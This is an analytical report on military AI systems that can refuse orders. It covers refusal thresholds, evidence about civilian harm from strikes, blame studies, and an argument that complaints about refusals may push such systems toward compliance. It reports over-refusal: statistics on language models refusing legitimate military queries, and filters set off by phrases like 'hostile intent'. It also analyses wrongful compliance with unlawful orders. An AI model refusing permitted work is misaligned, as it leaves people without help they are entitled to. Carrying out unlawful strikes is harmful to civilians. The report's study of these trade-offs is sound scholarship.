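# Visibility, blame and drift toward compliance in military AI that can refuse orders

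## The two errors of an AI that can refuse military orders

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, plan operations, find targets and, in some weapons, choose what to strike. Some of these systems can refuse instructions that conflict with rules the developer has programmed or trained into them. This is appealing because the law of war already requires soldiers to disobey certain orders, and a machine has no career to lose by disobeying. But such a system can make two errors, carrying out an order it should have refused or refusing a lawful one. Three parties have a stake in which error it makes: the commander, who gives the order and answers for its result; the procurer, the body that writes the system's requirements, buys it and accepts or rejects it; and the developer, the company or agency that builds it and trains its refusal behaviour. Because their stakes differ,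 they may over time make such systems refuse less and less.

### What it means for a machine to refuse

Arthur Holland Michel's 2026 essay *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* uses the term "agentic refusal" for cases in which a computerised system rejects or departs from an instruction in order to stay aligned with a higher goal. One example is a chatbot that will not explain how to make mustard gas. Another would be a weapon that is ordered to destroy a target but holds fire because many civilians are close by.

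A drone that loses its radio link and flies home has failed to carry out its order, but it has not refused it. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, set malfunctions aside and treat separately the cases where a machine has no choice, such as a household robot with a flat battery. On their account, a machine deliberately refuses a command only if it could execute the command, examines it before acting, and works within a chain of command where somebody can override its objection. They would let a user override a refusal based on illegality if the user understands the violation and accepts liability for it, but they would not let a user override a refusal based on danger to bystanders. An order for an unlawful strike on civilians is both illegal and dangerous to bystanders, so their scheme does not settle whether a user could override a refusal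 in the case that matters most here.

Weapons that can refuse orders are still mostly a proposal. Grimal and Pollard's 2021 law article, *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, starts with the landmine, which detonates when the pressure on it passes a set level and cannot refuse. A modern fighter aircraft can identify a threat and lock on to it, but its systems usually do not interfere once the pilot authorises the shot. One anti-ship missile already makes rudimentary distinctions between targets, and it is about the closest example in the article to a weapon that can refuse.

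What they propose is a machine that runs every order through a series of checks:

1. It authenticates the order.
2. It tests, continuously, whether the target is a military one, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken all practicable precautions.
3. It compares the order with treaties, military manuals and the rules of engagement (a force's own instructions on when it may use force), and looks for signs that the person giving it is acting from revenge or fear.
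4. It then either lets the order proceed or refuses it.

Refusal has three degrees of severity. In "passive" refusal, the machine reports its objection, and the commander may give a similar order again. In "active" refusal, it rejects the order outright but still allows similar ones, and in "preventative" refusal it blocks those too. Grimal and Pollard recommend only passive refusal for a nuclear launch, because they expect states to keep humans in control of strategic decisions.

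Language models, the systems behind chatbots, already refuse some military queries. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), US Army veterans wrote 221 queries that soldiers might realistically put to a model. The researchers counted outright refusals separately from deflections (vague answers, changes of subject) and from admissions that the model lacked the information. Nova 2 Lite had the highest rate of outright refusal, at 98.2%. DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7% of the queries, the most of any of the 31 public models. These figures overstate refusal in ordinary use because the veterans chose queries that models were likely to refuse. The team also works for EdgeRunner AI, which builds its own military models. Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, put 519 multiple-choice questions about US military law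 and ethics to 21 models and found refusals rare, but they had first screened violent content out of the questions.

Both tests concern requests that a model should answer. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports a test of the opposite kind, in which most models refused more than 90% of requests for help violating international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. It also calls this ability fragile, with no guarantee that it will survive long conversations, hostile users or greater autonomy. These studies tested different models with different prompts, so their figures cannot be combined into a single measure of accuracy. Both kinds of test are still needed, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on unlawful requests.

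Declining to answer a question is also different from declining an order, but the difference is shrinking. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) describes agents built on language models entering intelligence analysis, data fusion and battlefield management. Such an agent that declines to prepare a target file has in effect declined part of an order to attack.

If Holland Michel is right, not everyone who wants lawful warfare should want machines that can refuse orders. He notes that Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they "cannot…refuse an illegal order", which implies that a weapon able to refuse would be less objectionable. He replies that a machine that stops a person from breaking the law has not enabled that person to follow it, since the person still intended the violation. The difference may not matter at all to victims, but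 it matters for blame because it casts doubt on the usual assumption that a weapon's conduct reflects the choice of whoever commands it.

### Four outcomes and one threshold

An order is lawful or unlawful, and the system carries it out or refuses it.

| | The order is lawful | The order is unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| **The system carries it out** | rightful compliance | wrongful compliance |
| **The system refuses** | wrongful refusal | rightful refusal |

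"Wrongful" here means only that the system obeyed an unlawful order or refused a lawful one. Civilian deaths do not by themselves prove wrongful compliance, because the law forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage, but permits some attacks that will kill bystanders (a sample question from Johns and colleagues reflects this rule). An inquiry usually has to establish which kind of strike it was. A wrongful refusal is not always a moral failure, either. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) point out that the law of war permits force against legitimate targets without requiring it, and that people sometimes hold back where they could lawfully kill. A machine that refused a lawful order to carry out such a strike would commit a wrongful refusal in the table's sense, and might save lives.

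The line between the columns also differs between countries. US law presumes that military orders are lawful and protects disobedience only where an order is clearly unlawful, according to Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026). German law requires more of the soldier. Grimal and Pollard compare two refusals connected to the Iraq war. A US lieutenant refused to deploy to Iraq in 2006 and failed to persuade a court that he was entitled to refuse. A German major refused to work on a NATO software project that might have supported the war, and a German court acquitted him in 2005 on grounds of conscience. A procurer who wants a machine that can refuse orders has to choose one of these standards before anyone can count its errors.

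Even after the procurer has chosen, the system cannot know whether an order is unlawful. At best, it can estimate the probability. The refusal threshold is the probability at which it stops complying. With a threshold of 50%, the system refuses any order it rates as at least 50% likely to be unlawful. Raising the threshold means fewer refusals.

Suppose a system receives 1,000 orders. It rates 900 of them as 1% likely to be unlawful, 50 as 20% likely, 30 as 50% likely and 20 as 90% likely. If its estimates are right on average, the four groups contain 9, 10, 15 and 18 unlawful orders, for a total of 52.

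| The system refuses at an estimate of | Orders refused | Wrongful refusals | Cases of wrongful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 100 | 57 | 9 |
| 50% or more | 50 | 17 | 19 |
| 90% or more | 20 | 2 | 34 |
| never | 0 | 0 | 52 |

Raising the threshold from 20% to 50% makes the system carry out the 50 orders in the 20% group, which it previously refused. Forty of them are lawful and ten are unlawful. The same trade-off arises with any group that contains both kinds of order. If *p* is the system's estimate of the probability that an order is unlawful and *t* is the threshold, the system refuses lawful orders with *p* ≥ *t* and carries out unlawful orders with *p* < *t*. As *t* rises, the share of lawful orders refused can only fall or stay level, and the share of unlawful orders carried out can only rise or stay level. No threshold removes both errors, and the best one depends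 on how bad each error is.

At the 20% threshold in the top row, the system refuses 43 of the 52 unlawful orders, but 57 of its 100 refusals are of lawful orders. Unlawful orders are rare in the example, so a cautious system will often be wrong when it refuses, even if its estimates are good, and commanders who work with it would have reason to complain.

All this holds for a system of fixed accuracy. Better estimates can reduce both errors at once, and some wrongful refusals come from crude detection that a developer could repair. Johns and colleagues found models declining questions about weapons control, apparently because phrases such as "hostile intent" set off a violence filter. A model that assesses the situation instead of reacting to the phrase will refuse fewer lawful requests without necessarily assisting with more unlawful ones. A falling refusal rate may therefore reflect either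 a better ability to distinguish lawful from unlawful requests or a higher threshold. In language models, typically no engineer sets the threshold *t* as a number. Training examples, written instructions and filters shape when the model refuses, and *t* describes the resulting behaviour.

Nuclear strategy has a similar trade-off, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* summarises it as the demand that the weapons always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch without a legal order. Meeting one demand more fully tends to make the other harder to meet. For example, a lock that stops a rogue officer may also stop a loyal one whose superiors are dead. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, a blog post, quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's view that US commands were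 in effect "asked to do the impossible". A refusing AI faces the same two demands, but its "never" is harder to satisfy. Nuclear locks and codes mainly test whether an order is authentic, which corresponds to the first check in Grimal and Pollard's scheme, while a refusing AI must also assess the content of authentic orders. Nuclear launch orders are also almost unknown, whereas a battlefield system may handle many orders a day, so the people who run it would receive frequent complaints and have many occasions to adjust it.

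### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting such systems to refuse less and less runs as follows.

1. Wrongful compliance leaves victims whom others can see, name and count. Wrongful refusal leaves a counterfactual loss, one that people can establish only by estimating what would have happened had the system carried out the order.
2. People blame commanders for wrongful compliance. They blame the system or its developer for wrongful refusal.
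3. Those who set the threshold respond to the blame and the complaints that reach them.
4. What reaches them weighs more heavily against refusal than against compliance.
5. The threshold therefore rises in small steps, and the organisation comes to treat each new setting as normal.

The fifth premise describes what may be called drift toward compliance, in which many small changes raise the threshold without anyone deciding on the total rise. The direction of the drift follows from premises 3 and 4, but the claim that the steps are small and that nobody adds them up needs separate evidence. If a defence ministry openly ordered a system to stop refusing, that would be a policy, good or bad, rather than drift.

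Grimal and Pollard give a small example of the second premise. When they ask what should happen to a machine that wrongfully disobeys, their "very simple answer" is to reprogram it, since docking its pay would achieve little. That remedy falls on the system and the people who maintain it. They also ask whether a pilot should be court-martialled for ignoring a machine's advice to shoot if lives or even the battle are then lost. To convict, the court would have to find that a shot nobody fired would have prevented the loss.

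Premise 1 on its own, however, seems to support the opposite conclusion. If the visible error is the harmful strike, then the resulting deaths, photographs and inquiries are reasons for more refusal, and a procurer who feared scandal would lower the threshold for refusal. Premise 2 seems at first to weaken the argument further, because commanders who expect to be blamed for unlawful strikes have a reason to want a machine that stops such strikes. The argument holds only if this pressure for more refusal doesn't reach the people who set the threshold, or affects them less than complaints about refusals do.

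Complaints about refusals could push a military AI toward compliance. A commander learns of a refusal within seconds, even though any harm it causes isn't visible, and can complain to the developer the same day without having to prove that harm. Establishing that a strike was unlawful may take months of inquiry, and the findings may name the commander without mentioning the AI's threshold for refusing orders.

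## Which error is seen, and by whom

According to premise 1, wrongful compliance leaves victims whom others can see, while wrongful refusal leaves a loss that people can only estimate. This is true of the harm, but a commander or procurer can respond to an error only after learning of it. Calling an error "visible" can mean that someone has noticed that something happened, that someone has established that it was an error, or that someone has attributed the error to a person, an organisation or a machine.

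| | Who notices the event | What it takes to establish the error | What it takes to attribute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrongful compliance** | Victims and neighbours at once, the attacking force perhaps never | An inquiry into what the force knew and expected | Records of who, or what, chose the target |
| **Wrongful refusal** | The commander at once, hardly anyone else | A legal review of the order, and an estimate of the loss | Nothing more, since the system itself refused |

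On 3 May 2023 the US military announced that it had targeted a senior al-Qaeda leader in Syria. The same day the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation, published images from the scene and reported the death of a 60-year-old farmer, Lutfi Hassan Masto, alongside his sheep. Airwars (2023), a British organisation that investigates civilian deaths in war, recounts that more than a month passed before CNN revealed that the military had opened its most detailed kind of inquiry. *US military acknowledges errant drone strike last year killed a civilian* (Boccia, 2024) reports that after the inquiry Central Command, the US command for the Middle East, admitted that it had killed the wrong man but found that the strike had complied with the law of armed conflict. Local people noticed the harm within hours, while the military needed a year-long review to establish a mistake of fact and, by its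 own finding, had given no unlawful order.

If an AI had refused to carry out that strike, Masto would have gone on keeping sheep, and the White Helmets would have had nothing to photograph. Only the commander would have noticed the refusal, and would probably have seen it as a failure that let a senior al-Qaeda leader escape, when it had in fact saved an innocent man.

### Refused orders have no outcome

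The same gap in the evidence appears wherever a decision determines what people later find out. A judge, for example, can find out whether a defendant would return to court only by granting bail. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes its core as having to evaluate a new way of deciding with data from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

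Ordinary use of an AI that can refuse orders produces evidence about whether it should refuse more, but almost none about whether it could safely refuse less. In the earlier example, raising the threshold from 20% to 50% meant carrying out 50 more orders. A developer considering that change has no outcomes to consult, because the system refused all 50. Lowering the threshold to 1% would instead affect 900 orders that the system did carry out, so someone could examine the results.

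This problem has partial remedies. Ben-Michael and colleagues, whose work D'Amour discusses, have developed methods for estimating how a system performs under selective labels and have tried them in criminal justice. Armed forces using these methods would still need to know how the strikes that went ahead turned out. A lawyer can also review a refused order, because the legality of an attack depends largely on what the commander knew and expected beforehand. It is therefore easier to establish that a refusal was wrong than to establish what loss it caused, and premise 1 slightly overstates the difficulty. But a review can't recover facts that nobody had at the time, such as that the man in the field was a farmer, and legal staff would have to spend time on attacks that never happened.

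Computer scientists study a simplified version of this problem called "apple tasting". A learner, meaning an algorithm that improves with feedback, decides whether to taste each apple it is given. Tasting a bad apple and rejecting a good one both count as mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) describes the same rule with labels, where the learner predicts 0 or 1 and sees the true label only after predicting 1. In this report, 1 stands for carrying out an order and 0 for refusing it.

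Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, credit the model to Helmbold and colleagues (2000) and work out how the missing feedback affects the number of mistakes a learner makes. In one of the cases they consider, the learner's possible rules include a perfect one, which it has to find. With full feedback, the lowest achievable number of mistakes over *T* rounds either stays below some constant or grows in proportion to *T*. Under apple tasting, it can also grow in proportion to √*T*. Up to a constant factor, that would mean about 100 mistakes over 10,000 orders and 200 over 40,000, in cases where a learner with full feedback would eventually stop making them.

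Such a learner can find out whether it rejects too much only by tasting some apples it expects to be bad. A weapon system would have to carry out orders it rates as probably unlawful, which no armed force could defend. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) gives the learner some freedom to choose which case to judge next, but a battlefield system has to take orders as they arrive. Test orders with known answers are the obvious substitute.

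On its own, the apple-tasting model counts against the argument for drift toward compliance. The only mistakes the learner sees are the bad apples it has eaten, so an organisation that learned from outcomes alone would tend to become more cautious. But armed forces differ from this learner in two ways. When their system refuses an order, they get a signal from the commander's annoyance, though it carries little information about whether the refusal was right. And when their system complies, they often don't find out whether complying was a mistake. How much premise 1 supports the argument depends heavily on how often they find out.

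### How often armed forces find the harm they cause

The fullest comparison of official and independent counts of civilian deaths comes from the air campaign that a US-led coalition began in Iraq and Syria in 2014. The coalition has confirmed 1,475 deaths in 368 incidents. Airwars' independent tally, *U.S.-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria*, lists 8,264 to 13,360 deaths in 1,561 incidents. On these figures, the coalition has confirmed about a quarter of the incidents and between 11% and 18% of the deaths.

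Airwars's figure could be too high, because it relies on local reports and includes strikes that Airwars considers only likely to have been the coalition's. It could also be too low, because it excludes another 784 incidents that Airwars classes as contested and 435 with weak reporting. Both counts cover civilian harm from lawful and unlawful attacks alike. Showing that an attack was unlawful requires a further finding, and the proportion of unlawful attacks that a force confirms as unlawful may well be smaller than a quarter.

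Official counts can come much closer to independent ones. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports the Pentagon's acknowledged toll for 2025. All 153 died in three strikes in Yemen in April, according to NDTV's *US Military Operations Killed 153 Civilians, Wounded 243 In 2025*, and Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents there the following February. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) cites Airwars' count of at least 224 for the same campaign. But three strikes that kill an average of 51 civilians each are hard to overlook, and the deaths missing from official counts probably come disproportionately from smaller incidents.

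Outsiders have often been the ones to discover mistaken strikes. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians because the military had misidentified its target. The Pentagon at first said the strike had stopped an attack on the city's airport. Reporters for *The New York Times* then retraced the day of the targeted driver, an aid worker, and the Pentagon admitted the mistake less than three weeks after the strike. A farmer's death in a remote valley would have been much less likely to get this scrutiny than a strike in a capital city that the world's press was watching.

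After Kabul, the Pentagon tried to get better at finding such errors itself. Its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022 contained 133 actions under 11 objectives. According to ProPublica, the system had around 200 staff, and a report of harm was meant to lead to an assessment or an investigation, with the lessons going into training. An apple-tasting learner gets this feedback automatically.

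The Defense Department's inspector general, DoD OIG (2026), found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four. A platform for recording incidents in a standard form was due that October. Then the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the programme's central office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the programme stopped anyway. The Army ended funding for the platform, the steering committee stopped meeting, and staff left. One command official told the inspectors that he or she did not want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change.

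The Intercept reported that during 2025 the centre shrank from 40 people to nine, and Central Command's own team shrank from ten to one. After the US attack on Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to the command responsible and learned that the command had no mechanism for receiving such evidence.

The Pentagon disputes that it is breaking the law. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, by a staff member of an advocacy group for civilians in conflict, summarises the policy chief's defence that the department has designated a responsible official and still staffs the centre. The inspector general did not accept that this was enough. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) mentions that some of the cuts may be reversed. In Britain, too, a defence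 ministry review published in 2026 found that the ministry lacked adequate systems for tracking and investigating civilian harm, according to Airwars.

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, tested what remained of the US system. *US military still probing deadly attack on Iranian girls' school* (Hernandez, 2026) reported that in May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told senators there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions". By then Airwars had recorded at least 300 incidents, according to The Irish Times' *Top US commander dismisses reports of civilian deaths in Iran* (2026), and journalists had verified damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare facilities. Cooper conceded that his staff had investigated none of the incidents documented by the media and human rights groups.

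According to Just Security, he told a House committee five days later that he and his team had spent the weekend on the assessments, and that only one of the reported strikes on schools and hospitals matched a US attack. He could be right about some of them, since Israel was also fighting Iran and damage to a building doesn't show who caused it. But the military had needed a year to establish the facts about one farmer in Syria, and a weekend is a short time to assess nearly 40 sites.

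### The school at Minab

The strike Cooper acknowledged is also the best-documented recent case in which AI helped with planning. On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account of the Pentagon's inquiry, based on officials who asked not to be named.

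According to these officials, the military's records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although walls separating the school from the neighbouring base had been visible in satellite images for years. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff entered the outdated record into Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and coordinating operations, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. Maven had cut the time needed to work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some personnel expected it to flag outdated information, and nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the site.

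The strike on the school in Iran was impossible to miss, and some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Yet in September 2026 the government had still not publicly accepted responsibility, even as United Nations investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The inquiry had been nearly complete for months, but in October The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to withhold it until after the elections. An error can therefore be plain to the people who made it long before an inquiry has confirmed and attributed it in a way that others can act on.

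Attribution is harder still. The officials blamed old intelligence, compressed planning, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Maven helped people choose a target; it did not obey or refuse orders in the sense used here. The missing safeguard was a warning that some of those people wrongly believed they had.

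The Minab strike is some evidence against the argument for drift. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said these functions had already caught anomalies. News of a big enough error can therefore reach the developer before any official report and lead it to make the software more cautious.

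Investigators may be unable to establish whether AI was even involved in a smaller strike. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation with *The Independent*, a US military spokesperson said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes. Without that information, an investigator cannot tell whether a different refusal threshold would have stopped the strike. When a system refuses an order, however, the commander knows at once which system refused.

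### A thousand orders a month

An invented example shows how these differences affect the information a procurer receives. Suppose a system gets 1,000 orders a month, 20 of them unlawful. It refuses 16 of the unlawful orders and 49 of the 980 lawful ones. Inquiries establish one in ten of its wrongful compliances.

| What the system does | True number per month | What reaches the record |
|---|---|---|
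| Refuses a lawful order (wrongful refusal) | 49 | 65 refusals in all, with nothing to separate the two kinds |
| Refuses an unlawful order (rightful refusal) | 16 | as above |
| Carries out an unlawful order (wrongful compliance) | 4 | 0.4 established cases |
| Carries out a lawful order (rightful compliance) | 931 | routine entries |

The system makes about 12 wrongful refusals for every wrongful compliance. But in an average month the record shows 65 refusals and 0.4 established cases of wrongful compliance, a ratio of more than 160 to one. If each wrongful compliance has an independent one-in-ten chance of coming to light, a month with four of them has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of producing no established case. The procurer hears about refusals roughly twice a day and about an unlawful strike roughly five times a year.

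About a quarter of the refusals in the record (16 of 65) are correct. The commanders who gave those 16 orders presumably thought they were lawful, or would at least say so, and would complain about these refusals as well as the 49 incorrect ones.

Suppose the developer now raises the threshold, so that the system refuses only 24 lawful orders and 12 unlawful ones a month. Refusals fall from 65 to 36, and every commander can notice the improvement. Wrongful compliance doubles from four cases a month to eight, but established cases rise only from 0.4 to 0.8. If inquiries take a year, as the one into Masto's death did, the procurer will see no sign of the increase for the first year. After that, the procurer will have to distinguish about ten cases a year from about five, and the developer may have changed the system again by then.

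The detection rate of one in ten is an assumption, because nobody has measured how many unlawful strikes become established errors. If the rate were 24%, the share of civilian-harm incidents that the coalition accepted in Iraq and Syria, the record would contain about one case a month. Even perfect detection would yield only four, against 65 refusals. Most of the imbalance therefore arises because unlawful orders are rare and every refusal is noticed, whether it is right or wrong. Poor detection increases the imbalance and hides any change for longer.

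These are counts, and a procurer needn't give every entry the same weight. One established case on the scale of Minab could easily outweigh a year of complaints about refusals. The example implies only that almost all the information a procurer ordinarily receives will be about refusals, while reports of mistaken compliance will be rare and arrive late.

### When a refusal has a plain cost

Some refusals cause harm that nobody has to estimate. If a defensive system declines to fire at an incoming drone and the drone kills soldiers, the victims are identifiable members of the commander's own force.

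An attack in Kuwait shows roughly how much attention such deaths get. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone hit a US operations centre at Port Shuaiba and killed six Army Reserve soldiers. The drone went undetected, so this was not a case of a machine refusing to fire. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that the investigation ended in June and filled nearly 400 pages. The bereaved families received briefings, one of which lasted about three hours, and a survivor sent a whistleblower complaint to Congress. Several relatives still felt that nobody had been held to account, and the Army kept the report from the public. Even so, the Army had to explain the deaths to people with the standing to demand an explanation, and few families in Minab or rural Syria have that standing.

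If a system had refused to fire at that drone, its log would have recorded when it refused, and the explosion would have followed soon afterwards. The only counterfactual question left for investigators would have been whether the shot would have hit. In a comparable case with a human crew, the US frigate *Stark* fired at neither of the Iraqi missiles that struck it in 1987.

Air defence also mostly avoids the one-sided feedback of apple tasting. If the system holds fire, the object keeps flying, and somebody soon learns whether it was a missile or an airliner, and so whether holding fire was right. When an attacking system spares a man, he may walk out of view before anyone learns whether sparing him was right. Premise 1 therefore fits attacks on people and buildings well but air defence badly.

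This limits the premise, but it gives little reason to hope that armed forces will keep their systems cautious. In defence, a refusal that gets people killed can be visible in all three senses, and those people are the procurer's own. A procurer that has lost soldiers after a defensive system held its fire may well want fewer refusals from every system, including attack systems, where nobody can see how many of the refusals were right.

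## Who is blamed for each error

According to premise 2, people blame commanders for wrongful compliance and the system or its developer for wrongful refusal. But "blame" can mean several things. A party is causally responsible if its action or inaction caused the harm. It is morally blamed if people think it did wrong and deserves reproach, and it is legally liable if a court can punish it or make it pay. It may also suffer career consequences, such as a reprimand or a lost command, or a lost contract for a company.

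People can be blamed for a strike even if it was lawful. For example, someone can accept Central Command's finding that the strike on Lutfi Hassan Masto, a Syrian farmer, was lawful and still blame the people who mistook him for an al-Qaeda leader.

| | After wrongful compliance | After wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal responsibility** | The commander who gave the order and the system that carried it out | The system, and anyone who could have overridden it |
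| **Moral blame** | Commander, operator, system and developer, in shares that vary between experiments | Probably the system; researchers have hardly asked about anyone else |
| **Legal liability** | The commander, if a prosecutor can prove the necessary knowledge or neglect | Nobody under criminal law; possibly the developer under its contract |
| **Career consequences** | The commander, if an inquiry establishes the error | The developer, which can lose business, and the commander if the mission fails |

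Premise 2 also treats "the system or its developer" as a single target. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, reviews experiments in which people judged the two differently. In one, participants read about publicised AI failures involving a moral violation. They attributed more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. In another, people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by a machine, and expected the developers to pay more. People can therefore expect a developer to pay for an error without thinking the developer did wrong.

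### A pilot, a drone and an AI

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017; later a 2019 book chapter) reports three survey studies, which are the experiments closest to premise 2. Malle's lecture slides, *Perceived Mind and Morality of Machines*, include the full story that participants read.

An Air Force pilot is flying a surveillance drone over a terrorist compound. Two suicide bombers are about to leave for a crowded place, where they would probably kill dozens of people. A missile would almost certainly stop them, and military lawyers and commanders have approved the strike. The pilot then notices a child playing inside the blast radius, and a simulation estimates an 80% chance that the missile would kill the child. The pilot must launch or cancel.

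Some participants read about this pilot, and others read the same story with a fully autonomous drone or an AI "decision agent" in the pilot's place. The decision-maker launched the strike in half of the versions and cancelled it in the other half. Participants rated how much blame the decision-maker deserved and explained their rating. The first study had 501 ratings and the second had 541, with 66 to 104 people for each combination of decision-maker and choice.

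More than 80% of participants thought the decision-maker should launch, whether it was a person or a machine. Participants blamed the human pilot more for cancelling than for launching, by 0.55 standard deviations in the first study and 0.58 in the second. If the ratings followed a bell curve, there would be about a 65% chance that a random participant who read that the pilot cancelled would assign more blame than one who read that the pilot launched. Participants blamed the drone about as much for cancelling as for launching, and the same was true of the AI.

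Many participants refused to judge the machines. Only 72% were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI and 51% about the drone, and the comparison above leaves out the rest. Some of those who refused wrote that a machine has no moral compass, or that its programmers were to blame.

Malle and colleagues attribute the difference to the chain of command. A pilot who launches does what superiors approved, which partly excuses the child's death, while a pilot who cancels goes against them. People do not see a machine as part of that hierarchy, so they neither excuse it for obeying nor blame it for disobeying. The participants' explanations fit this account. Depending on the version and the study, up to 37.5% of those judging the pilot mentioned command, compared with at most about a fifth of those judging a machine.

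To test the account further, the researchers changed the story so that the lawyers and commanders said either choice was supportable and let the pilot decide. Cancelling then no longer defies anyone, so the gap should shrink if defiance is what people object to. In the slides, Malle still calls the explanation a "working hypothesis".

These results only partly support premise 2. People do blame a machine for calling off an approved strike, but they blame it about as much for launching one, and only the human gets more blame for refusing.

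The experiments also omit wrongful compliance, which is half of what premise 2 covers. Cancelling an approved strike closely resembles wrongful refusal, but launching it is not wrongful compliance, because lawyers had cleared the strike and most participants agreed with it. Participants also did not rate the commanders who approved the strike. A proper test would add a clearly unlawful order and have participants rate the commander and the developer as well as the machine.

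### Is a refusal an omission or an act of disobedience?

Omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act as worse than an equally harmful failure to act, suggests that a system that refuses should receive little blame. Spranca, Minsk and Baron demonstrated the bias in 1991 with stories such as one about a tennis player whose rival is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. People judged the player more harshly for recommending the dressing than for keeping quiet while the rival ordered it. Refusing to fire is also an omission, since the weapon kills nobody and only fails to prevent whatever the target does next.

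Yet the pilot who cancelled the strike had also failed to act, and participants blamed that pilot more. Malle's theory of blame, which *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* summarises, suggests why. In this theory, blame for unintended harm depends on whether someone had a duty to prevent it and was able to. A subordinate with a lawful order has such a duty, while a bystander who keeps quiet may not. A commander whose order has just been refused will therefore probably see disobedience where an outsider might see only a failure to act.

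Omission bias may not protect machines from blame for failing to act. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, used a story about a runaway train with four miners aboard. A repairman or a robot can switch it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner instead of four. Participants blamed the repairman more for switching the train than for leaving it alone, as omission bias predicts, but they blamed the robot more for leaving it alone. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, compared participants in Japan and the United States and described the two groups' judgements as parallel.

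Participants blamed the robot for inaction about 0.6 standard deviations more than they blamed the human repairman. Malle thinks people forgive the repairman because they imagine how hard it would be for him to sacrifice someone. When the researchers rewrote the story so that the robot "struggles with the difficult decision", the gap fell to 0.25 standard deviations.

In both the strike and the mine stories, people excuse the human for a reason they don't extend to the machine. The pilot who launched was following orders, and the repairman who did nothing could not bring himself to kill. A machine that wrongly refuses would therefore get no leniency for merely failing to act, which is what premise 2 requires. But a machine that carries out an unlawful order would also get no leniency for obeying, whereas under premise 2 the commander takes the blame.

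Most refusals by an attack system would also give the public little to be angry about. *How Humans Judge Machines*, a book based on dozens of experiments in the United States, concludes that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Outside air defence, the public can seldom see the outcome of a refused strike. Blame for a wrongful refusal would then have to come from the commander, but the participants in these experiments were members of the public, not officers whose orders a machine had refused.

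### How much blame a machine takes for a harmful strike

If people blame machines for unlawful strikes too, the asymmetry in premise 2 weakens. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2023) tested this with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the story they read, a general sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory. On the way, the pilot bombs soldiers who are surrendering, which is a war crime. The pilot is an experienced human in half of the versions and an AI in the other half. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how morally responsible the pilot and the general were.

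Participants in all three countries were quite willing to hold the AI morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. This suggests that a general would get somewhat less blame for sending an AI than for sending Woods. But EMEX2 committed the crime of bombing the soldiers on its own initiative, so the result applies only loosely to a weapon that does exactly what its commander told it to do.

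*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) tests a situation closer to an unlawful order. One party instructs another to carry out a hack, and the human and the AI swap roles across versions of the story. When the AI had a medium degree of agency, participants assigned more causality and blame to whoever did the hacking than to whoever gave the instruction, regardless of which was the human. By analogy, people might blame a weapon more than the commander who ordered it to carry out an unlawful strike. The analogy is limited because a user typing instructions has neither a commander's authority nor legal duties.

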